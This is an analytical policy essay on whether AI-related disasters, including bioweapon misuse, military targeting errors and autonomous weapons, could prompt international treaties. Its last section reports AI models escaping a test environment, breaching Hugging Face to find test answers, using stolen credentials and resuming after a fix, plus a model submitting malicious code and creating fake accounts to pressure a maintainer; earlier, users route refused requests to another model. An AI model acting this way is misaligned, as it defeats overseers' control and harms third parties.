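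Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this with certainty of its current models. Anthropic now blocks many biological questions on its strongest models, including some that legitimate scientists ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss.

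Governments are also worried, but they are unevenly prepared. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. According to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration, but at times under Trump nobody there worked only on biosecurity. OpenAI has since briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats.

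### Was it deliberate, and did AI matter?

After an outbreak, investigators would have to establish that somebody caused it on purpose. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers until the commune's leader accused his associates a year later. The anthrax letters of 2001 were plainly deliberate, but the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, an American army scientist who had just died. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists the letters, COVID-19 and a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain as cases whose origins investigators struggled to determine.

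AI could make biological attacks harder to attribute. In August 2026, scientists reported that AI had composed complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, thinks AI could design agents that existing attribution methods can't trace, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The commission also thinks that AI can help investigators keep up, but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next attack.

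Proving that AI made a difference is a separate problem, because it requires comparing what happened with what the attacker would have managed without a model. Suppose a model makes attackers *r* times as likely to succeed, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The chance that a particular successful attacker needed the model is then 1 − 1/*r*. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a single laboratory task, which would give a chance of about 30%. The chance exceeds 50% only when *r* is above 2, and reaches 80% when *r* is 5.

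These figures are only a rough guide, since a real attack involves much more than one task, but they show that AI could raise the danger considerably while its role in any one attack stayed doubtful. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold laboratory uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, about half the outbreaks that occurred with that uplift would have happened without it.

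The public might not care about such calculations. A transcript of a chatbot answering the attacker's questions would convince most people that AI was to blame, even if the same answers were available in a library.

### What a company's records could show

A transcript of the attacker's conversations with an AI model would have to come from the company whose model the attacker used, or from the attacker's own devices. The company's records may show what a user asked, when, and how the model responded, including any refusals. Payment details and network addresses may also lead investigators to a new suspect.

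Five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show both the value of such records and how people get around them. In one, a blocked request for help with a grant application led the company to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of content. Its developer also built a mechanism that sent questions to a competitor's model if Anthropic's would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a single account relayed messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

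If an attacker had worked this way, Anthropic might have only a list of refusals, while the useful answers were in another company's records or not recorded at all. Companies also delete old conversations, and a company that found evidence that its product had played a role in a massacre would have reasons to keep quiet. A government could reduce these problems by requiring companies to keep records for longer, though this would reduce everyone's privacy somewhat.

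Even complete records may leave the user's purpose unclear. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim they intended harm. One studied venoms with the stated aim of finding new painkillers, although the same work could have produced paralysing agents.

Open-weight models leave far less evidence. When one runs on a private computer, no company sees the questions, blocks the answers or closes the account. Police would have to identify the attacker without the company records that could help them if the model were hosted. If they then seized the computer, they might find the model and perhaps some saved conversations.

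An attacker who expects surveillance will therefore prefer an open model if it is good enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer Reflection compared its new Beam model with an existing rival, Kimi K3, to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus with only their assigned model to help them, and did no laboratory work. Such comparisons measure only what a new release would add, so if each release is only slightly more helpful than the last, every one can pass while the total help available keeps growing.

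### A foiled plot, a contained attack and a pandemic

An incident's size heavily affects how far it could get along the chain from harm to treaty. The entries below are judgements that assume no better system of attribution exists when the incident occurs.

| | Foiled plot with logs | Contained attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | A few to perhaps thousands | Possibly millions |
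| Was it deliberate? | Clear, if the plotters stated their aim | Usually clear in the end | Perhaps never settled |
| Did AI matter? | Logs show the help, but nobody knows if the plot would have worked | Police have suspects and devices to examine | Investigators may not know whose records to search |
| Governments' capacity to negotiate | Normal, with little urgency | Near normal, with great urgency | Poor for months or years |
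| Likely early result | Information-sharing and tighter company safeguards | Measures against terrorists | Emergency measures and mutual accusation |

A foiled plot would provide the best evidence but create the least pressure for a treaty. Google has already reported a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. That incident was far less serious than the Cuban missile crisis. Governments may also keep a foiled plot secret to protect their sources, and critics can say the plotters would have failed anyway.

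A contagious disease may spread for weeks before doctors notice it, and by then the first patients may be far from the place of release. Natural outbreaks are common, so deliberate release would be only one theory among several. The government that controls the site and the early samples may not want foreigners to examine them, especially if those foreigners suspect one of its laboratories. During the pandemic, officials would also be closing borders and competing for vaccines. They would be using AI to develop those vaccines, so a halt to AI could seem perverse even to people who blamed AI for the disease.

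In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to a weapons programme (Lewis, 2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*). A similar mistake about a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

A contained attack therefore seems the most likely of the three to lead to an agreement. It would kill people, leave a crime scene and produce suspects, while foreign ministries would still be working. However, the anthrax letters fit most of that description, and they did not persuade the United States to accept biological inspections.

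### Four answers to the same attack

Governments could respond by controlling the physical materials instead of AI. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies that make it, and many of these companies voluntarily screen customers and orders. They check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, a method that is poor at catching new or altered ones. Mandatory screening would work regardless of which AI model, if any, an attacker used, and it would cost AI companies nothing. The United States issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Tightening these rules would be among the easiest responses to an attack.

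If the attacker had used a downloaded model, the natural demand would be for limits on open-weight models. Governments could require tests before release, or ban the release of any model with certain biological abilities. Neither measure would remove the copies already in circulation, and one country that kept publishing such models could undo the effect of other countries' limits. Developers of hosted models also have a commercial interest in such limits. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Nobody can enforce those programmes on a model that runs on a user's own computer.

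Another response would be to use more AI for defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in testing AI models and in AI to spot outbreaks, develop treatments, trace attacks and screen DNA orders. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines testing requirements for developers with public investment in making biological attacks harder to carry out. Such spending is sensible even without an attack, but it also creates agencies and companies that depend on better AI, which would make it harder to halt AI development later.

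Supporters of limits on frontier AI itself would have to explain why screening and safer access were not enough. Their best argument is that biological skill comes with general ability and spreads beyond the developer's own models. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological capabilities even when few of the answers concern biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If so, each advance at the frontier eventually reaches people whom no company has checked. The argument is reasonable, but its connection to the attack is indirect, and a government that wanted to look decisive would have easier measures available.

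COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though the pandemic may have started in a laboratory. Few laboratories do such work, so a ban would have cost far less than a halt to frontier AI.

### A shared interest in stopping terrorists

The United States and China would have reason to reach an agreement because no major power gains from a terrorist with a contagious weapon. An epidemic that begins in one country can reach its rival within days, and neither can deter a group that has no territory and may not fear death. The two countries could therefore agree to secure their companies' models, screen DNA orders and warn each other of plots without either giving up any advantage it has in AI. Security Council Resolution 1540, which already obliges every country to keep biological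 weapons from non-state groups, would give them a legal starting point.

All of this can happen while both countries train ever larger models. In the earlier game, a terrorist attack increases the harm a country expects from letting others have dangerous AI, but does little to change the benefit of building it under guard. It might even make leading more valuable, since the leader would expect to have the best defences. The attack would be a reason for a narrow agreement on access, but only someone who already doubted that companies can control their models would see it as a reason to stop building them.

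Lewis doubts that even the narrow agreement can be achieved. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis inspired a generation of arms agreements because leaders on both sides feared the same war, and that AI negotiations would need a similar shared fear. In August 2026 he saw little sign of it in Moscow or Beijing. He also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. An attack could create the shared fear, but that suspicion could remain.

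Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use because they may infect the attacker's own side, and that AI does not change this. This should reassure governments more about attacks by other governments than about attacks by terrorists, some of whom would accept the risk.

Suspicion between states may be the larger obstacle. Anthropic's cases mostly concerned state-linked research. When the company checked 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Weber, a former Pentagon official, says that Russia, China and North Korea are developing banned biological weapons and that their researchers must not have the most capable models. According to NTI, if China is shut out of a powerful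 technology, it may assume the worst about American intentions, including on biological weapons, and respond in kind. Evidence of misuse would then intensify the rivalry that a treaty has to overcome.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the American offer

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, already bans these weapons. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them as weapons. They also may not help anyone else do so. The ban applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus that AI designed. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for countries that had the weapons first.

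But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's original sponsors, later ran a vast secret weapons programme called Biopreparat, and most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or its ally may hold a veto.

Biology is also hard to inspect. A laboratory can use the same germs and machines for a vaccine or a weapon, and its staff can clean up quickly before a visit. Governments fear that inspections would expose their defences against biological attack, and companies fear losing trade secrets. Lewis notes that earlier proposals even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can grow dangerous microbes. The talks on verification collapsed in 2001, and the parties did not agree to set up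 a new working group to strengthen the treaty until 2022.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests a modest version, in which software would compare what governments declare with their purchases, budgets and scientific publications. It might flag, for example, a busy laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask the government about it.

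The available declarations provide little information. In 2025, 113 countries submitted the voluntary annual reports that the convention asks for, but only 39 let anyone read them. A system that relied on public information would therefore subject the most open countries to more scrutiny than the secretive ones. Governments would also want to know who ran it, and many would not trust an American system to judge them.

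The working group's session in December 2025 produced only draft reports, which recommended another working group on compliance and verification. According to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026), the convention still had no independent body able to check compliance in November 2026. Software could still help governments ask better questions about a laboratory that had stopped releasing information, but finding out what was happening inside would require a visit, which no party has to allow.

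## Military evidence: weapons failures and the autonomous weapons talks

Armed forces, as well as terrorists, could cause an AI disaster. In that case, the states that would have to sign a treaty would be the ones using the technology. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had guns that can do this against incoming missiles since around 1980, so there is a long record of how governments react when automated weapons fail.

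Military systems can fail in four ways. A weapon may kill civilians or soldiers on its own side, two automated forces may start a fight that neither government wanted, or a computer may report a nuclear attack that isn't happening. Armed forces are used to treating the deaths of civilians and their own soldiers as accidents, with an inquiry, a repair, and perhaps some compensation. A rival power usually has little at stake in these accidents. But an unwanted fight or a false nuclear warning could pull the rival into a war, so these failures are the most likely to frighten both sides.

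### When the dead are civilians

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles and can run almost automatically. Aegis data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew came to believe that it was an Iranian fighter descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

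The navy's investigation blamed stress and expectation more than the equipment, though it recommended clearer displays. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The United States kept Aegis, and several other navies bought it.

Five years before that, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Governments responded within nine months by adopting an amendment to the main civil aviation treaty, requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment restricts what pilots and commanders may do but does not limit the weapons themselves. Even so, it did not come into force until 1998.

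The best-known recent case is the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that included Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

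People and software seem to have passed along the same mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The main intelligence database still listed the site as a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Planners then had days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

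Some military personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. As part of the remedy, it later added software functions to recheck the intelligence behind a target. Responsibility was still disputed, even though the strike was horrifying and the software's maker was well known. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, because people chose and approved the target.

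### When an army hits its own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a returning British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The batteries worked in a largely automatic mode that left operators only seconds to overrule the computer. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

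The army changed its firing procedures, training and software. Britain and the United States were close allies, and neither sought an international rule. Two decades later, Ukraine was asking its allies for as many Patriots as they could spare.

Such losses continue, and they rarely stay in the news for long. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, and on 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16, whose pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) does not connect either incident with AI. Two days after the F-16 was shot down, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

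### When machines could start a war

Nobody has recorded two automated forces starting a battle by themselves. The closest case was between American units in 2003, the day after the Tornado's loss. An F-16 pilot received a warning that a missile radar had locked on, and fired at the radar, damaging it. It belonged to a Patriot battery. Each side had reacted to a machine's misidentification of the other. The shooting stopped there because both sides were American.

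Even very reliable machines would make such mistakes if they met often enough. Suppose two drone fleets patrolling the same strait meet 100 times a day, and a drone wrongly opens fire in one encounter out of 10,000. The fleets would meet 36,500 times a year, so the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year would be 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰, or about 97%. These numbers are invented, and one shot need not lead to a war, but the other fleet could fire back before an officer on either side understands what happened. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

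False nuclear warnings have a longer history. On 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet early-warning centre reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers corrected the system, and the government kept the incident secret. People elsewhere learned of it only in the 1990s, so it could not have persuaded any other government to negotiate.

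Russia and the United States did respond jointly to a later scare. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Partly because of such incidents, the two countries agreed in 1998 to share warnings of missile launches. In 2000 they agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow to do this, but it never opened.

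An exchange of fire between drones at sea is more likely to lead to a treaty than a false warning of nuclear attack, because both sides would know about the exchange and could survive it. If an officer catches a false warning in time, nobody dies and the government can hide the error. If nobody catches it, the resulting war may leave no governments to negotiate a treaty.

### How gradual adoption weakens a shock

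Armed forces are gradually handing decisions to software. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In Sudan, drones, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. Ukrainian forces have also attacked with ground robots alone, and in April 2026 they captured a position using only unmanned machines.

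People disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone. Experts say there is no evidence that such weapons are in use yet, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, while activists say forces have used them in a few places. Anews points out that public information often doesn't show how much a human took part in an attack. A drone that loses contact with its pilot for the last few seconds looks much the same from the ground as one that chose its own target.

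A sudden change of opinion is less likely because each new system does slightly more than the last, and each failure resembles one that people have already heard about. A massacre by autonomous drones would have been unimaginable to most people in 2010. After years of footage of drones chasing people in Ukraine, it might look like a worse case of something familiar.

### Why armies would probably keep the weapons

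Commanders have several reasons to respond to a failure by improving the weapon. Autonomous drones can work without a radio link, react faster than people and take risks that would otherwise fall on soldiers. Ukraine's General Staff says robots have reduced casualties among its personnel by up to 30%. Current weapons also have obvious room for improvement. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

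Fear of a rival adds to the pressure. In its April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor it. According to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision also expanded the guidance on civilian harm only weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation into Minab, though a spokesperson described it as the product of several years' work. The Pentagon insists that a human still takes part in critical decisions.

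Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for working out the details, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The counterargument is that a better weapon does not prevent accidental escalation, and a faster one may make it worse. Neither side gains from a war that began with a software error. The United States and the Soviet Union understood this about their navies. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, they agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other, such as keeping clear and signalling their intentions, without either navy giving up any ships.

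Rival powers could agree on similar rules for drones, and a frightening clash would make that more likely. A limit on autonomy would be much harder to check. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update could remove the step at which a human approves an attack, and the drone would look the same.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments have debated a limit on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

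The parties set up a formal expert group in 2016 after three informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but not that a new treaty was needed.

An apparent shock came in March 2021, when a UN panel reported that drones in Libya had hunted retreating soldiers the year before with weapons programmed to attack without a link to an operator. Many news outlets called this the first attack by an autonomous weapon, though the panel did not say whether the attack had killed anyone. Nine months later, the CCW's five-yearly review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking. Japan, the United States and others had blocked progress towards binding measures, according to The Japan Times (2021). Fortune (2021) reported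 that an American delegate called the result "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's parties responded the next month by giving the expert group three more years. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* criticized the decision for tying the convention to a low level of ambition. The group could draft the elements of an agreement but not decide whether it would be binding.

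Much of the drafting concerned definitions, which determine which weapons a government may have to give up. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe disputes over whether to cover only "lethal" systems and whether a weapon must identify a target as well as select and attack it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted identification included, because a definition without it might cover existing guided missiles.

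Most experts and governments favoured a treaty with two levels. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports a version in which states would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly. They would restrict the rest by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

Political support grew, but the United States, which had voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, voted against the next one in December 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. The 2025 resolution passed with 164 votes, and China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shifts partly to the change of US administration and to greater international tension.

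In September 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. It describes the weapons it covers and affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to whether they are predictable, reliable and explainable. Austria nonetheless wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations.

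Russia said it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

### The November 2026 conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

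The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end. IBTimes UK reports that no other state supported the demand. On the last day, Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*.

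The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group will work for two more years on an instrument and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain voluntary, and the parties would still have to agree by consensus. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted it fell short of the Secretary-General's goal. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

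The ICRC had hoped that recent events would add urgency. It argued that events in 2026 had shown that AI systems could act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The main opponents were not persuaded.

No autonomous weapon had caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so we can't infer from the result how governments would respond to one. But the result shows that a disaster would have to persuade the United States and Russia, since alarm in another 20 countries would make little difference without them. If both did change their minds, diplomats would at least have a text that the two governments have already accepted as a starting point.

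### Going around the countries that object

The CCW can produce a ban when the major powers are willing. In 1995, its parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used such weapons widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. No disaster preceded it, but few commanders depended on these lasers.

Campaigners who have lost patience with consensus prefer the example of landmines. In the early 1990s, mines killed or injured many thousands of people a year, most of them civilians, but no single explosion shocked the world. In May 1996, the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten restrictions on mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Supporters negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty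 that December.

The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it still influenced some countries outside it, because it helped make the weapon disreputable and international trade in mines nearly stopped. The United States largely avoided using these mines for decades. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, especially on exporters and on armies that care about their reputation.

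The landmine treaty also shows that members may leave when they feel threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, since Russia had never given up its mines. States that feared a neighbour's autonomous weapons would probably feel the same pressure. Armies also value autonomous weapons far more than they valued mines in 1997, so the countries that matter most have more reason to stay out of a treaty restricting them.

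### A nuclear promise without a disaster

The United States and China have reached one agreement on military AI without an accident to prompt it. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials reported a broader understanding on military decisions after talks in November 2026.

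The 2024 statement is evidence that rivals can agree on AI before a catastrophe. But it required almost no change from either government, since neither was planning to let a computer launch its missiles. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It also allows the use of AI to analyse satellite data and advise the humans who decide whether to launch, and a modern version of the 1983 false alarm would probably begin there. Petrov had a reason to doubt the computer, but an officer whose system had been right for years and could explain its conclusion fluently might find it harder to disagree.

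### Why a weapons treaty would leave frontier models alone

The Geneva talks concern what a weapon does after someone activates it. The 2025 draft defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A frontier model in a data centre does not fit that description. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and a small drone can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs. A company could use such a model to write better drone software, and a treaty might ban the drone without restricting the model.

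The September 2026 text narrowed the subject further by dropping references to design and development. It also concerns the laws of war, which do not cover a company training a civilian system in peacetime. The UN deliberately separates military from civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues note that its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses.

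A weapons treaty would not have covered the Minab strike either. Claude helped rank targets, but humans approved the strike, so the system was not an autonomous weapon under the draft definition. A stricter rule might have required those humans to have more time and better information, but it would not have limited how much compute Anthropic could use to train its next model.

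## Observed reactions: what the AI incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, while a developer was testing its AI models, the models broke into another company's computers. Nobody died and the damage was small, so the incident cannot show how governments would react to a catastrophe. But it was a real loss of control at a leading company, so governments' response over the next few months partly tests the idea that a shock leads to a treaty.

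### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced an intrusion into part of the systems that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to autonomous AI agents, which reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that its services use). The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. Tampering would have been much worse, because other developers download them.

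Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI was responsible, but not whose.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some of their safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at other services.

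In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The company did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It linked this activity to the breach the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that in early July OpenAI's agents caused an outage in a service the company used for testing. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had compromised the service, and resumed work, believing it had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents were coordinating again by a different route. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

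Attribution would be very difficult after a biological attack, but here it took only eight days from the end of the intrusion. Hugging Face and OpenAI both had detailed records, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Most importantly, OpenAI admitted that the AI was its own. If it had kept quiet, as a criminal or a spy agency would have, Hugging Face might still know only that somebody's AI had broken in.

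Another test went wrong the same month at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's own assessment, the testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

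### What governments did, in order

The table lists the main official steps of 2026 by type. A unilateral step is one a government takes alone. A binding step would create a legal obligation between governments, and the table contains none.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May | The US and China discuss an AI protocol in Beijing | Confidence-building |
| June | A US executive order seeks early access to new models | Voluntary |
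| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models | Unilateral |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Unilateral, if it passes |
| 21 September | Leaders publish a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Voluntary |
| 21 September | A UN scientific panel publishes its first thematic brief | Voluntary (advice only) |
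| 25 September | The US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Confidence-building |
| 29 September | Trump signs an accord with AI companies | Voluntary |
| 9 November | Leaders and companies issue the Paris Call | Voluntary |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Confidence-building |
| November | The UN chief asks states to begin talks on a risk framework | Voluntary |

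Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the June order, under which the government asked companies to let it see top models up to 30 days before release. The toughest measure came on 12 June, before the breach, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, a version of which took part in the breach weeks later. So before the breach, American officials were already worried about these models and had found a way to restrict them without consulting any other country.

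Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess them. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026), Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

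That makes the Call the closest any group of governments came in 2026 to asking for the mechanisms of an AI non-proliferation treaty. It is still far from a treaty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call sets no thresholds, creates no agency and makes no testing compulsory.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

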